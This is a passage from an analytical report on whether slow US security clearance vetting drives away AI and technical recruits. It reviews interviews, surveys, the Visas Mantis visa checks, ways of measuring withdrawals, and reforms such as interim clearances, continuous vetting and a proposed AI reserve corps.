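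### What the Institute for Law & AI heard in interviews

The Institute for Law & AI published a more detailed account focused on AI specialists in November 2025. Its researchers interviewed current and former US officials involved in AI policy and national security, consulted AI security experts outside government, and reviewed public documents. They wanted to know whether the government could bring in outside specialists within days or weeks during an emergency, such as the theft of a powerful AI model. They often attribute statements to "one expert" or "multiple interviewees", so readers can't tell whether a given speaker ran a hiring office, worked in security, or had once waited for a clearance.

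The Institute estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information takes at least six months and often about a year or more. These estimates fit the official averages for mid-2025. High-risk cases have become much faster since then, so waits of a year are probably less common now than when the Institute did its interviews.

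The evidence for the study's estimate that expedited hiring takes three to six months is uneven across the three hiring routes that the Institute considers most promising:

| Hiring route | Who is eligible | Time to hire |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Staff of universities, nonprofits and government-funded research centers | Typically 3 to 6 months, up to a year |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company employees | Could be fast, but internal reviews may slow it |
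| Schedule A appointment | Varies, but most versions allow company employees | Typically weeks or months |

The three-to-six-month figure is best supported for assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, where it comes from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on the federal workforce. Agencies cannot use the Act to borrow people from companies, where the Institute finds AI security specialists are most concentrated. Hiring those specialists may sometimes take only weeks, in which case the clearance would make up nearly all of the wait.

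By the Institute's ranges, a recruit could wait 9 to 18 months if an agency finishes hiring before it starts a Top Secret case, or 6 to 12 months if it does both at once. The longer estimate may count some weeks twice, because the assignment figure runs up to the person's start date and so may already include some vetting. The Institute recommends that agencies make clearance decisions and conduct suitability reviews at the same time, which suggests that at least some currently do one after the other.

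Interviewees also described delays that don't show up in average processing times. People who already hold clearances can wait weeks or months when they move between agencies, even if their existing clearance is at or above the level the new job needs. One expert said that contractors sometimes have even more trouble. Employers who hire only cleared people therefore seem to avoid just part of the wait.

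Interim clearances can save several months, according to the Institute's experts, but some agencies restrict the people who hold them so tightly that they can do little. A machine-learning researcher who starts work under these restrictions counts as hired but may leave out of frustration before her full clearance arrives. Her departure would look like ordinary turnover in the agency's records.

Agencies also treat past drug use differently. Experts told the Institute that some show almost no tolerance, while others overlook use from several years earlier. Some agencies grant waivers to people they badly need, but apparently without consistent standards, and a waiver probably adds time. An engineer who used cannabis in California three years ago could be accepted by one agency and rejected by another. Delay would be only part of the reason for losing any such recruits.

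The study offers limited evidence on attrition because it does not investigate why AI specialists choose not to work for the government. It only suggests likely reasons: freer research in universities, faster decisions in companies, the wish to work on the most advanced models, and much higher pay. According to the Institute, the best-paid researchers at leading AI companies can earn seven or even eight figures a year, while an expert appointment in government paid at most about $163,000 in 2025. The Institute does not include slow vetting among these reasons, although it does list clearances as a major barrier to bringing in specialists during a crisis.

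### The government's own admission

The officials in charge of vetting agree that it drives away recruits. In its report for April to June 2026, the Performance Accountability Council wrote that "many otherwise qualified candidates have foregone working for the government" to avoid the vetting experience. The Council's leaders come from the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department, so they are well placed to know.

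The statement gives no number, period or occupation. The Council also had a reason to make it, because criticizing the old process helps to justify the new one. The sentence ends a paragraph on what vetting has "traditionally" been like, just before the report turns to reforms. On the same page, the Council says it needs better data to evaluate its performance in this area. The statement is best read as the informed opinion of senior officials, and it adds little to what Crall said in 2019 about how many people leave.

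The Council also points to uncertainty as a cause of withdrawals, separate from the length of the wait. Agencies, companies and applicants regularly complain that they can't find out where a case stands. A recruit with another job offer can usually ask that employer for two or three more weeks, but that makes little sense if she doesn't know whether her clearance is two weeks or six months away, and turning the offer down is risky. In early 2026, DCSA opened an online platform that lets applicants track their status. If uncertainty drives many of the withdrawals, the platform could reduce them even if processing times don't change.

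### How much weight the testimony can bear

Slow vetting very likely loses the government some technical recruits, because candidates sometimes accept other offers when they have to wait months for a government job. A Marine general, a congressional commission, a nonprofit executive and the council that oversees vetting all described the problem within a seven-year period.

The agreement is weaker evidence of how many recruits are lost. Statements like these would sound much the same whether 3 percent of technical recruits withdrew or 30 percent did. They are also not fully independent, so their number can make the claim seem better supported than it is. The Institute for Law & AI cites the AI commission, and GAO's 2017 warning about candidates taking other jobs repeated one from 2005.

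Most of the speakers also had something to gain. Crall wanted more hiring staff, and the clearance process he criticized belonged to another agency at the time, since the Defense Department had not yet taken over federal background checks. Andersen was rebuilding an agency that his own administration had shrunk. Anastasoff's organization promotes technology hiring, and the Institute was recommending an expedited clearance track for AI specialists. Hiring officials see withdrawals that nobody else does, so the best-informed people often have budgets to defend. Their interests don't make their accounts untrue, but their impressions can't replace a count of withdrawals.

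Pay is the most common rival explanation, but it is more convincing for people who never apply than for people who withdraw after accepting an offer. Someone who accepts a government job already knows the salary. If she withdraws four months later, the salary hasn't changed, but companies have had four more months to make her a better offer. Low pay makes such an offer more attractive, so raising pay or shortening the wait might each have kept her, and it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. Withdrawals after an accepted offer are therefore much better evidence about delay than a general shortage of AI specialists.

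Those withdrawals are also the losses agencies are least likely to notice. An employee who resigns leaves a personnel record. Such records allowed Andersen to report six resignations in a day, and GAO to report in March 2026 that a research group at the Internal Revenue Service had lost 63 people who worked on AI, a case MeriTalk also described. A recruit who takes another job may leave only an email to the hiring manager. According to the Institute for Law & AI, GAO found in 2023 that the Defense Department had significant problems identifying its own AI workforce. The department is therefore unlikely to have tracked the AI specialists it nearly hired.

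### What a good record would contain

Agencies could measure the loss with information that mostly already passes through their hiring and security offices. For each conditional job offer, a useful record would include:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date of the offer and date the person accepted it | Sets the starting point for the wait and the number of people at risk of leaving |
| Occupation and clearance level | Separates machine-learning researchers from, for example, guards and accountants |
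| Dates of each stage, including hiring paperwork | Shows which office the person was waiting for |
| Whether the person could start early, and on what work | Shows whether interim access keeps people |
| Outcome: started, refused, withdrew, offer canceled, still waiting | Keeps withdrawals apart from refusals and budget cuts |
| Reason for withdrawing and next employer | Helps separate delay from pay, location and worry about the checks |

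Analysts would have to account for the people who are still waiting. Suppose an agency makes 200 conditional offers, and by the end of the year 120 people have started work, 12 have been refused, 30 have withdrawn and 38 are still waiting. Dividing 30 by 200 gives a loss of 15 percent, but that is too low because some of the 38 will withdraw later. It is better to divide withdrawals by the time everyone spent waiting. If the 200 people waited an average of four months each, they waited 800 months in total, and 30 withdrawals in 800 months is a rate of 3.75 percent a month.

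At that rate, about 17 percent of recruits would withdraw during a five-month wait and about 7 percent during a two-month wait, so the shorter wait would save about 10 recruits in every 100. This assumes that people leave at a steady rate. If most withdrawals happen in the first few weeks, because recruits change their minds about the job, a shorter process would save fewer.

The agency would also need a comparison group that faces little or no vetting, since some recruits withdraw from any job. It could use recruits who already hold a clearance it accepts at once, or recruits for similar technical posts that need no clearance. If 8 percent of the comparison group withdrew and 17 percent of the other recruits did, vetting would account for roughly 9 percentage points. Part of that difference could still come from who already has a clearance, since people who have worked for the government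 before are probably more committed to it.

Even perfect records of job offers would miss people who never applied and engineers whom employers passed over because they lacked a clearance. To estimate how many people never applied, researchers would have to survey qualified people outside government. To estimate how many engineers were passed over, they could start by counting the technical job advertisements that require an active clearance.

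The Performance Accountability Council scheduled work to begin in September 2026 on connecting the government's hiring software to the electronic form that applicants fill in for their investigation. Officials should then be able to match job offers to vetting cases and see which cases ended without a decision. DCSA's planned survey could show why, if it goes to people who withdraw as well as those who get a decision.

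CISA would not need to wait for either, because it knows who its 250 recruits are and when it made each offer. If it reported a year later how many had started, how many it had turned down and how many had taken other jobs, those figures would measure vetting attrition better than all the testimony since 2019.

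## Surveys and before-and-after comparisons

Without good records of job offers, researchers can estimate the loss from slow vetting by asking recruiters and candidates why hires fell through, or by comparing similar applicants in periods of long and short waits. Either method could produce a monthly withdrawal rate, but the available surveys and audits do not give one. The surveys mostly concern rejected offers or people's attitudes to government work. The clearest case of a sharp change in waiting times is a US visa check on foreign scientists, for which officials recorded the waits but not how many people gave up.

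### Surveys of recruiters

In 2026 the recruitment site ClearanceJobs asked recruiters why candidates with security clearances turn down job offers. The site earns its money from the market for cleared workers, and the defense contractor Leidos sponsored *The 2026 Cleared Recruiting Guide* (ClearanceJobs, 2026), which contains the results. In its own summary, ClearanceJobs (2026) reports that 43 percent of recruiters named higher pay as the reason, while 34 percent said the candidate already had another offer. In previous years, rival offers had been the most common reason. The summary omits the number of recruiters and the wording of the question.

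The two answers overlap. A candidate who leaves for higher pay usually has another offer, so a recruiter could give either answer for the same refusal. Some of the change since earlier years may come from how recruiters chose between the two.

The bigger problem is that these candidates already held clearances and turned down the job offer. An engineer who accepts an offer and then withdraws in the fifth month of an investigation differs from them because she knew the salary when she accepted.

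The hiring times in the same summary are more useful. Recruiters took about 32 days on average to fill a cleared position, 44 days if the job needed a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, and 69 days if it also needed a full-scope polygraph. Nearly a third of recruiters said cleared technical jobs took 41 to 60 days to fill. By comparison, the average High risk vetting case took 148 days in early 2026.

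Employers could not fill Top Secret jobs in 44 days if they regularly put candidates without clearances through the whole vetting process. Unless recruiters count a job as filled when a candidate accepts, they must be hiring mostly people who already have clearances.

A 2012 ClearanceJobs survey of hiring managers and recruiters, conducted after government processing times had fallen, gives some evidence on whether employers change this habit when vetting speeds up. In *Hurry up and Wait* (ClearanceJobs, 2012), 63 percent said their recruiting practices had not changed. *Security Clearance Wait Times Frustrate Recruiters, Applicants* (Security Magazine, 2012) adds that 19 percent had changed them because of the faster processing, for example by hiring people without clearances when their firms could wait. Seventeen percent recruited only people with active clearances.

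One explanation is that employers who have learned to avoid uncleared applicants need to see several years of consistently fast vetting before they trust the process again. In that case, little of a reform's benefit would appear in the first year. But some of the 63 percent may have been hiring uncleared people all along, and so had nothing to change.

### Surveys of candidates

In *The Future of Civilians in National Security* (2023), Kuzminski, Grogan and Pouchet of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined what draws people to national security jobs and what puts them off. In February and March 2022 they surveyed 261 people and held 18 focus groups with a total of 59 participants. They advertised through universities, professional associations and social media, so the participants were volunteers, mostly well educated and already interested in government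 work.

One question in the survey asked respondents to choose between two hypothetical job offers made at the same time. One was a federal job on a subject they cared about, and the other was similar work in the private sector "for twice the salary". The 122 people who answered split evenly between the two.

Participants who preferred the private job said in focus groups that pay was not their only reason. Some had considered the wait between a government offer and the first day of work, which they thought a clearance could stretch to years. Others expected quicker decisions and more accountability in a company. Answers to the salary question therefore partly reflected the expected delay, and Kuzminski and colleagues could not tell how many of the 61 people who chose the private job were thinking of the wait.

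A survey could measure how much a longer wait deters researchers by assigning respondents at random to one of two hypothetical government jobs, identical except that one starts in one month and the other in seven. Both groups would have the same private offer as the alternative, so a difference in the share choosing government would come from the stated wait. Answers about hypothetical jobs are weaker evidence than real withdrawals, but such a survey would be cheap and could include the AI researchers whom agencies most want.

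Some focus group participants had taken on debt for graduate degrees that they needed for national security jobs, and then could not afford to wait for a clearance. They took private sector work instead of jobs they wanted and were qualified for. Low government pay may have contributed, but these cases are among the clearest evidence that the government loses recruits because of the wait itself.

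Delay also led agencies to cancel offers. Some students accepted summer internships in the autumn, waited nearly eight months for their clearances, and then learned that the agency had rescinded the offer. Another had already rented a place in Washington when clearance delays stopped the internship from going ahead. An agency that counted only candidates who withdrew would miss the rescinded offers, though delay caused them just as directly.

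The loss may also outlast the vacancy. Mid-career participants who had given up on federal hiring had since taken on mortgages and leases that a government salary could not cover, so a faster process ten years later would not have brought them back.

Kuzminski and colleagues do not say how many participants had left during the wait. Some of the stories probably date from years when vetting was slower, since the average Top Secret case took 422 days in 2019 but 170 days in late 2021, shortly before the survey. The participants included engineers, but Kuzminski and colleagues do not report their results separately. Science and engineering students did say they lacked mentors who could advise them on government careers, which suggests agencies lose some technical people long before vetting starts.

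### Losses caused by the rules and the forms

Other surveys and interviews concern what vetting officials ask about, which a faster process would not change. *Updating Personnel Vetting and Security Clearance Guidelines for Future Generations* (2021), by Marek Posard and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, examines how the lives of younger adults fit the national guidelines for clearance decisions. They found that younger people are more likely to have student debt, cryptocurrency, and foreign-born friends or relatives, and to have worked or studied abroad. They considered marijuana use a declining concern, and online conduct and nonmedical use of prescription drugs growing ones.

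Their work helps predict who will face extra questions and therefore probably wait longest. A machine-learning graduate in her twenties with loans, some cryptocurrency and a doctorate from an international laboratory is a good example. The work does not show how many people like her gave up.

Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, studied security vetting from the applicant's side for the Performance Accountability Council's program office. They held four interviews with government vetting specialists in two agencies, attended three online sessions with industry security officers, and reviewed earlier RAND research. They concluded that confusing and inconsistent guidance can discourage qualified people, though they heard about applicants' feelings second-hand, from professionals who deal with them.

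One industry participant counted 74 yes-or-no questions in the vetting questionnaire. Others reported that some applicants think student debt or foreign travel automatically disqualifies them, a mistake that RAND researchers also found in applicants' social media posts. Applicants who drop out because of this mistake would do so even if vetting took one week, so clear advice before they apply would do more to keep them than extra investigators.

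One poll gives a percentage for people who gave up, but the cause is again a rule. Marijuana Moment's *One In Four Young Adults Say Federal Marijuana Employment Policies Prevent Them* describes a survey by ClearanceJobs and the Intelligence and National Security Foundation. Thirty percent of respondents aged 18 to 30 had either declined to apply for a job or withdrawn an application because of the marijuana policies for clearances. The figure combines the two groups, so it cannot give a withdrawal rate even for drug policy. It is also not evidence of loss to delay, because a one-day process would have lost these people too.

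The government has begun to survey applicants about their experience, but too early in the process to measure attrition. In June 2025 DCSA (2025) launched a survey about its electronic form. The agency's plan for an applicant survey describes collecting feedback during the initiation phase, while people are still filling in the form and before the long wait begins. An engineer who finds the form easy in March and takes another job in July would be recorded as satisfied.

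### The Visas Mantis checks

Researchers can learn more from a sudden change in waiting times than from a survey, because they can compare what people did before and after it. Between 2003 and 2004, the State Department sharply cut the wait for a visa check called Visas Mantis. The check covers foreigners coming to the United States rather than recruits for classified work, but it also delays scientists and engineers in sensitive fields for security reasons.

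A consular officer starts a Mantis check when an applicant's background or plans could involve technologies on the government's Technology Alert List. The officer tells the applicant that the visa is temporarily refused and sends the case to Washington. In 2003, the State Department's Bureau of Nonproliferation, the FBI and other agencies reviewed these cases. The other agencies had 15 working days to object, but State had agreed to wait for the FBI's answer in every case.

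GAO's *Border Security* (2004) examined a random sample of cases involving science students and scholars that consular posts sent for security checks between April and June 2003. The checks took 67 days on average, including the time to notify the post. Some cases never reached the FBI because the requests were in the wrong format. GAO's *Border Security* (2005) reported State Department averages of 75 days in October 2003 and about 15 days in November 2004.

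The fall from 67 to 15 days is therefore correct as a rough description, but the 67-day average covers a sample of science applicants, while the 15-day average covers Mantis cases of every kind. The 15-day average may also be too low, because the State Department left out cases still pending in November 2004. If officials grouped cases by the month in which posts sent them, a November case would count only if Washington had answered within a few weeks.

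This can be checked against the number of pending cases. In October 2004, 63 cases had been pending for more than two months. They made up 9 percent of all pending cases, which implies a total of about 700. Consular officers were sending roughly 20,000 cases a year, or 55 a day. By Little's law, the average wait was about 700 divided by 55, or 13 days. Most applicants probably did wait only about two weeks by late 2004.

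In one respect, the Mantis program is a better test of attrition from vetting than security clearances, where withdrawals are hard to separate from refusals. Fewer than 2 percent of Mantis checks led to a denial, so nearly all the applicants who gave up were people the United States had no security reason to turn away.

### Why the faster visa checks did not yield a loss rate

The State Department had no count of the people who gave up. In 2004 GAO reported that the department's systems could not show how many visas it had issued to science students and scholars, how long those applicants waited, or how many had gone through a Mantis check. University officials worried about losing top students to other countries, and witnesses had raised the delays at a House Science Committee hearing in March 2003. The officials had reason to worry, but no one could tell from State's data whether those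 students were being lost.

Total student arrivals could not have settled the question either, because the effect would have been too small to see. If 3.75 percent of applicants gave up each month, as in the earlier example of an agency with 200 job offers, about 8 percent would have left during a 67-day wait and about 2 percent during a 15-day wait. The faster checks would have kept about 6 more applicants in every 100, or about 1,200 of the 20,000 people checked in a year. Consular officers issued about 519,000 student and exchange visas in fiscal year 2003, so an extra 1,200 arrivals would have raised the total by about a quarter of one percent.

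Other obstacles were much larger. Officers refused about 128,000 student visa applications and 55,000 exchange visa applications that year. Some may have been temporary refusals during a Mantis check, but there were too few checks to account for most of them. Applicants also had to wait for an interview, usually two to three weeks at the posts GAO visited. In Chennai the wait reached 12 weeks in the summer of 2003, which could have been longer than the security check that followed.

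The government changed several things at once in 2004, so even a good count of withdrawals would not have isolated the effect of speed. According to GAO, these changes included:

- The State Department set up a dedicated Mantis team, gave consular officers more guidance and began to track cases electronically.
- The FBI still received the cases but stopped routinely clearing them, and the other agencies agreed to respond within 10 working days.
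- Mantis clearances stayed valid for longer, so some applicants no longer needed a new check for each visa.
- The department reminded posts to give students and scholars priority for interviews.

A student deciding whether to apply in 2005 therefore faced a shorter check, fewer repeat checks and possibly an earlier interview. If applications had risen, nobody could have known how much the shorter check contributed. The FBI's smaller role also matters to anyone who wants to copy the reform, because checks may have become faster partly through less scrutiny rather than better management.

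Chinese applicants accounted for more than half of all Mantis cases. Chinese students and scholars could still get only six-month visas that allowed two entries, so those who flew home to visit family might need a new visa to return. The United States had proposed longer visas for both countries' students, but the Chinese government had not agreed.

The visa case also suggests that a monthly rate may be a poor measure for some groups. Students have to arrive by the start of term. A check that ends a week before then does no harm, but one that ends a week after may make a student miss a semester or lose their place. The loss therefore depends on how many people wait past the deadline. These are mostly the slowest cases, which an average can hide. Kuzminski and colleagues' summer interns were in the same position. Experienced engineers with no fixed start date are more likely to drop out gradually,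 as other offers arrive.

### Comparison groups

Analysts could have learned more from the Mantis episode by comparing applicants from the same country in different fields. Students of nuclear engineering and students of history from one country faced the same interview queues and world events, but the check applied mostly to the engineers. If the number of students turning down their places had fallen after 2004 in engineering but not in history, the faster check would have been the likely reason.

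The United Kingdom has a similar check that would suit this method. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign nationals need a certificate before they can study or do research in sensitive technical subjects. Citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other countries are exempt. The scheme covered only students until 2021, when the government extended it to researchers. Universities could compare researchers who need a certificate with exempt researchers, before and after the change.

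With invented numbers, the comparison would look like this:

| Researchers who turned down or gave up a post | Before the change | After the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationals who now need a certificate | 5% | 14% | 9 points |
| Exempt nationals | 4% | 6% | 2 points |

The exempt group's increase is probably what would have happened without the scheme, for example because salaries elsewhere rose. Subtracting it leaves 7 points attributable to the scheme. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which would be doubtful if, say, China had started a large program that same year to bring its scientists home. The method would measure the effect of the whole scheme, including refusals and any dislike of the questions. To isolate the effect of the wait, universities would need to compare people who received their certificates quickly with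 people who received them slowly.

Before-and-after comparisons need a comparison group because candidates may turn down more job offers for reasons unrelated to vetting. In a general job market survey by Gartner (2026), a research and consulting company, 48 percent of candidates had accepted their most recent job offer in the last quarter of 2025, down from 54 percent a year earlier and 85 percent two years earlier. Economic worry seems to be part of the reason. Thirty percent of the employees Gartner surveyed in December 2025 preferred to stay in their current job because of economic volatility, even if they had a better offer. Highly skilled employees were more likely than others to stay.

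Those figures cover people who refused an offer, not people who withdrew after accepting one, and they do not cover waiting time. But acceptance fell by 37 percentage points in two years for reasons unrelated to clearances. An agency that compared its own losses in 2023 and 2025 might mistake the change in the job market for much worse vetting, or the change might hide a real improvement.

Differences between employers are also a poor guide to the effect of delay. Kuzminski and colleagues cite an average of 98 days for the federal government to bring a new worker on board, more than twice the private sector average. The government may well lose more candidates than companies do, but it also pays less, asks for more paperwork and offers fewer locations. Comparing candidates at a single employer removes those differences, but hiring managers often move fastest for the people they most want,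 who also tend to have the most offers. Such candidates might withdraw at a high rate despite a short wait, which would make delay look less harmful than it is.

### What each design can isolate

| Evidence | People covered | What it can show | Why it gives no monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearanceJobs survey, 2026 | Recruiters, describing candidates who already had clearances | Why cleared candidates refuse offers | The candidates were not waiting for a clearance |
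| ClearanceJobs survey, 2012 | Hiring managers and recruiters | Whether employers hire differently when vetting speeds up | It covers employers' habits, not candidates |
| Kuzminski and colleagues, 2022 | 261 volunteers, plus 59 people in focus groups | That some people left because of the wait | No count of offers, waits or withdrawals |
| Marijuana Moment's poll | Young adults | The share put off by drug policy | It combines non-applicants with withdrawals |
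| GAO's Mantis reports, 2004 and 2005 | Visa applicants in sensitive fields | How far and how fast a security wait can fall | No count of people who gave up |

None of these sources gives a withdrawal rate per month of waiting. Kuzminski and colleagues offer the best evidence that the wait itself drives people away, and the Mantis reports describe the sharpest change in the wait, but neither gives both the length of the wait and the number of people lost.

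DCSA could estimate much more accurately how many recruits withdraw because of the wait by using cases it already handles. Investigators are probably busier in some parts of the country than in others, so two similar engineers may wait very different times just because of where they have lived. If the agency compared recruits from busy and quiet areas who were seeking similar jobs at the same clearance level, the difference in withdrawals would be mostly due to the wait. It would have to check that the areas did not also differ in how many technology companies were competing for these recruits.

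If 17 percent of recruits withdrew in the slow areas and 7 percent in the fast ones, such a study would need about 160 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical test. If the true figures were 8 and 5 percent, it would need more than 1,000 in each. An office with a few dozen technical recruits could not run the study alone. DCSA handles enough cases to run it, provided it can tell which involved scientists and engineers and which ended because the candidate took another job.

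## What happened when vetting was made faster

US officials have sped up security vetting twice since the backlog peaked in 2018, but they did not record either time whether fewer recruits withdrew. The reforms do give evidence on which measures shorten a recruit's wait and what risks those measures bring. Several things usually changed at once, so each improvement has possible explanations other than the official one.

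### The 2018 changes

In June 2018 the Director of National Intelligence and the head of OPM relaxed several investigation rules. Investigators could do more interviews by telephone or video and use some electronic records in place of visits. Officials could also defer many reinvestigations of clearance holders and run automated checks instead. Pending cases fell from about 725,000 to about 200,000 by 2020. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) calls this first phase of the reform a success.

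Deferring reinvestigations shrinks the queue without speeding up anyone's investigation. If reinvestigations made up 28 percent of cases at the peak, as they had in 2017, there were about 200,000 of them, and removing them all would account for at most two-fifths of the fall in the queue. An increase in investigators must account for some of the rest, because NBIB was still training staff and its newest fieldwork contracts were only 18 months old.

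The rule changes probably helped too. In 2017 NBIB expected its most feasible staffing plans to return the inventory to normal no earlier than fiscal year 2022, but the inventory got close more than a year before that. Recruits benefited later. Top Secret cases still took an average of 422 days in 2019, partly because officials were finishing old ones.

### The 2025 review team and the hiring freeze

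In October 2024 DCSA assigned a team to find out why its investigations took so long. In an April 2025 press release, DCSA said the team had made more than 40 recommendations and that pending cases had fallen by 24 percent, from 291,200 in September 2024 to 222,700.

The team found a lot of unnecessary work. The electronic application form triggered full reinvestigations of people who only needed to update their details, and a change to the form cut reinvestigations by 54 percent. Some people had two investigations open at the same level or higher. DCSA also cut repeated reviews of investigators' reports and changed the form so that computers could handle more of the 520,000 education and federal employment checks it makes each year.

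Some investigations had continued after a "loss of jurisdiction", generally meaning that the government no longer had a reason to vet the person, for example because they had withdrawn or left the job. DCSA may therefore already hold a partial record of the recruits it lost. The press release does not include the number of such cases.

DCSA's starting figure was about 32,000 higher than the Council's total for the same month, probably because the Council counts only initial cases. By late April 2025 the gap had narrowed to roughly 10,000. If the other case types explain the gap, nearly a third of the 24 percent fall came from cases that were not delaying any new recruit, although dropping them freed investigators for other work.

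The Council attributes the 56 percent fall in the inventory during 2025 to DCSA's reforms. But on January 20 of that year President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring, which should have reduced the number of new cases. The freeze exempted the military and jobs in national security, immigration enforcement and public safety, so it probably reduced clearance cases less than it reduced federal hiring as a whole.

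According to the Council's figures, DCSA finished about 541,000 initial Moderate and High risk cases in the year to March 2026, and its inventory fell by about 114,000. That implies roughly 427,000 new cases. If agencies had sent 27 percent more, the queue would not have shrunk. Analysts would need the previous year's number of new cases to see whether the freeze mattered. They could also use the hiring counts that GAO has collected from the largest agencies for 2025.

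The timing supports both explanations. The inventory fell by 15,000 in the last quarter of 2024, before the freeze. The largest quarterly drop, 53,000, came between October and December 2025, when a government shutdown closed many offices for six weeks. DCSA pays for investigations from fees it charges other agencies, so its investigators could probably keep working while fewer new cases arrived.

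The inventory rose again in spring 2026, partly because agencies sent more requests, although the Performance Accountability Council had forecast a further fall. The rise suggests that low demand had contributed to the earlier fall. Investigations kept getting faster that quarter, which suggests that DCSA had also become more efficient. However, a longer queue takes months to fully affect the averages. More requests may follow, since the Army lifted its civilian hiring freeze only in September 2026, according to Federal News Network.

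Candidates may not have noticed much of the improvement. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported that most Top Secret investigations took 120 to 240 days in March 2026, but that many candidates still waited six months to a year or longer once adjudication, polygraphs and complications were included. Agencies and contractors were also lukewarm about the wider reform when GAO surveyed them for a 2025 report, according to Doubleday's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*.

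### Starting work on partial checks

An agency can shorten the wait by making a preliminary determination, in which an official reviews partial information and lets someone start work before the investigation is finished. The official looks for problems in the questionnaire and checks the person's fingerprints against criminal records. "High-yield checks" are searches of the records most likely to reveal a serious problem. Most interviews with former employers, neighbors and friends come later.

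The reported times are very short compared with the full process:

| Average days | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary determination, April to June 2026 | 11 | 24 |
| Goal for preliminary determinations by the end of fiscal year 2028 | 25 | 45 |
| Full process, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 | 148 |

At the illustrative withdrawal rate of 3.75 percent a month used earlier, an employer would lose about 17 percent of recruits over 148 days and about 3 percent over 24 days. Few other reforms could keep as many recruits from withdrawing. The Performance Accountability Council reported that thirteen agencies made more than 144,000 favorable preliminary determinations in 2025 and saved an average of 132 days on each.

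The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of workers undergoing vetting can start work before a final decision. It has to ask each agency for the data separately, and only about half responded in the latest round. If those agencies handled half of all cases and 80 percent of their workers could start early, the share across the government could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent, depending on the agencies that did not respond.

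The average times are also uncertain. Thirty agencies now say they can report them, up from two in fiscal year 2024, but they do not all measure the same way. The Council first gave an average of 13 days for Moderate risk cases in the last quarter of 2025, then changed it to 26. The goals for 2028 are about twice as long as the current averages, which makes little sense if the averages represent all agencies. Perhaps the quickest agencies are the ones reporting, or the goals use a different starting point.

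The 80 percent estimate includes many jobs unlike an AI researcher's. Preliminary determinations jumped in the spring of 2026, largely because the Department of Agriculture tripled its cases in the lowest vetting tier. High-risk cases at the Department of Homeland Security doubled. The Council does not give a separate percentage for people in Top Secret posts, or for scientists and engineers.

Starting early on an interim clearance helps a researcher only if she can do research, and some agencies' restrictions on interim clearances may prevent that. A machine-learning engineer might be able to write general-purpose software but not test it on classified data or discuss the problem it is meant to solve.

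She may also fail to qualify for an early start. An official who sees cannabis use and a long list of foreign contacts on her questionnaire has reason to wait for the full investigation. Preliminary determinations therefore work best for people with simple histories, who would usually have waited the least. Even if she qualifies, she has to leave her current job knowing that the final decision could go against her. A researcher with a secure post may prefer to wait or withdraw.

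### Continuous vetting and the queue

The automated checks of continuous vetting have now replaced periodic reinvestigations. DCSA stopped offering almost all periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. Agencies ordered 7,716 of them in the first quarter of 2025 and 73 in the second quarter of 2026.

Officials estimate that continuous vetting finds troubling behavior three years earlier than reinvestigations did for people in High risk positions and seven years earlier for those in Moderate risk ones. Some of that gain comes from the long gap between reinvestigations. If officials reinvestigated Secret clearance holders every ten years, a problem arising at a random time would go unnoticed for five years on average. The seven-year estimate probably assumes that many reinvestigations were late. The Council also reports 1.13 new alerts needing action each quarter for every 100 people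 enrolled.

A person must examine the alerts. GAO testified in February 2026 that alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Some require a new investigation, and these follow-up cases tripled to 27,000 in the spring of 2026.

Continuous vetting still probably creates less investigative work than the old system. In 2017 about 200,000 reinvestigations were pending, more than seven times the number of follow-up cases in June 2026. Each follow-up case starts with a possible problem, though, so it may take longer than a routine reinvestigation. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported that after complaints from contractors, DCSA was collecting more information on how it resolves alerts.

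### Reciprocity and a pre-cleared reserve

Reciprocity means that one agency accepts a clearance another has granted, so the person does not have to start again. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA took an average of 40 days to make reciprocity decisions in spring 2019, 2 days by mid-2021 and 1 day from spring 2022. The average rose to 2 days in spring 2026.

Faster reciprocity decisions look like the most successful reform, but the figures cover only DCSA's decisions within the Defense Department. The Institute for Law & AI's interviewees described much longer waits for transfers between agencies. GAO found the government's reciprocity data too unreliable for oversight.

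Some of the delay came from missing paperwork. An agency might also accept the clearance but still have to decide separately whether the person was suitable for federal employment. In September 2025 OPM let agencies base that decision on an existing favorable clearance decision. Computer systems remain a problem. In June 2026 GAO's priority recommendations for the intelligence director's office still covered the systems used for reciprocity, according to the contracting news site ExecutiveGov.

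Reciprocity does not help a researcher who has never held a clearance. It may make her less attractive to employers, because contractors have less reason to sponsor someone new when cleared people can transfer faster.

The Institute for Law & AI has proposed vetting AI specialists before the government needs them. Members of a national AI reserve corps would keep their ordinary jobs, train together and work for the government during a crisis, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The Institute suggests housing the corps in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Agencies could also keep specialists on "zero-hour" contracts and call them in when needed.

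A reserve would not shorten the vetting, but the delay would do much less harm. A researcher with a salary and interesting work has little reason to withdraw in the fifth month, and the government has no unfilled post while it waits. Nobody has tried this for AI specialists, so how many would join is unknown.

Vetting a reserve of 200 people would be fairly cheap. An agency pays over $5,000 for a first Top Secret clearance, so the investigations would cost about $1 million, before pay and training. Contractors' employees need a new clearance after 24 months without access to classified information, so the reserve might have to give its members regular work with such material. Non-citizens would still be ineligible. People who own shares in AI companies would also face conflict-of-interest rules, and many would not want to sell those shares for a few weeks of government service.

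### Automation and the delayed computer system

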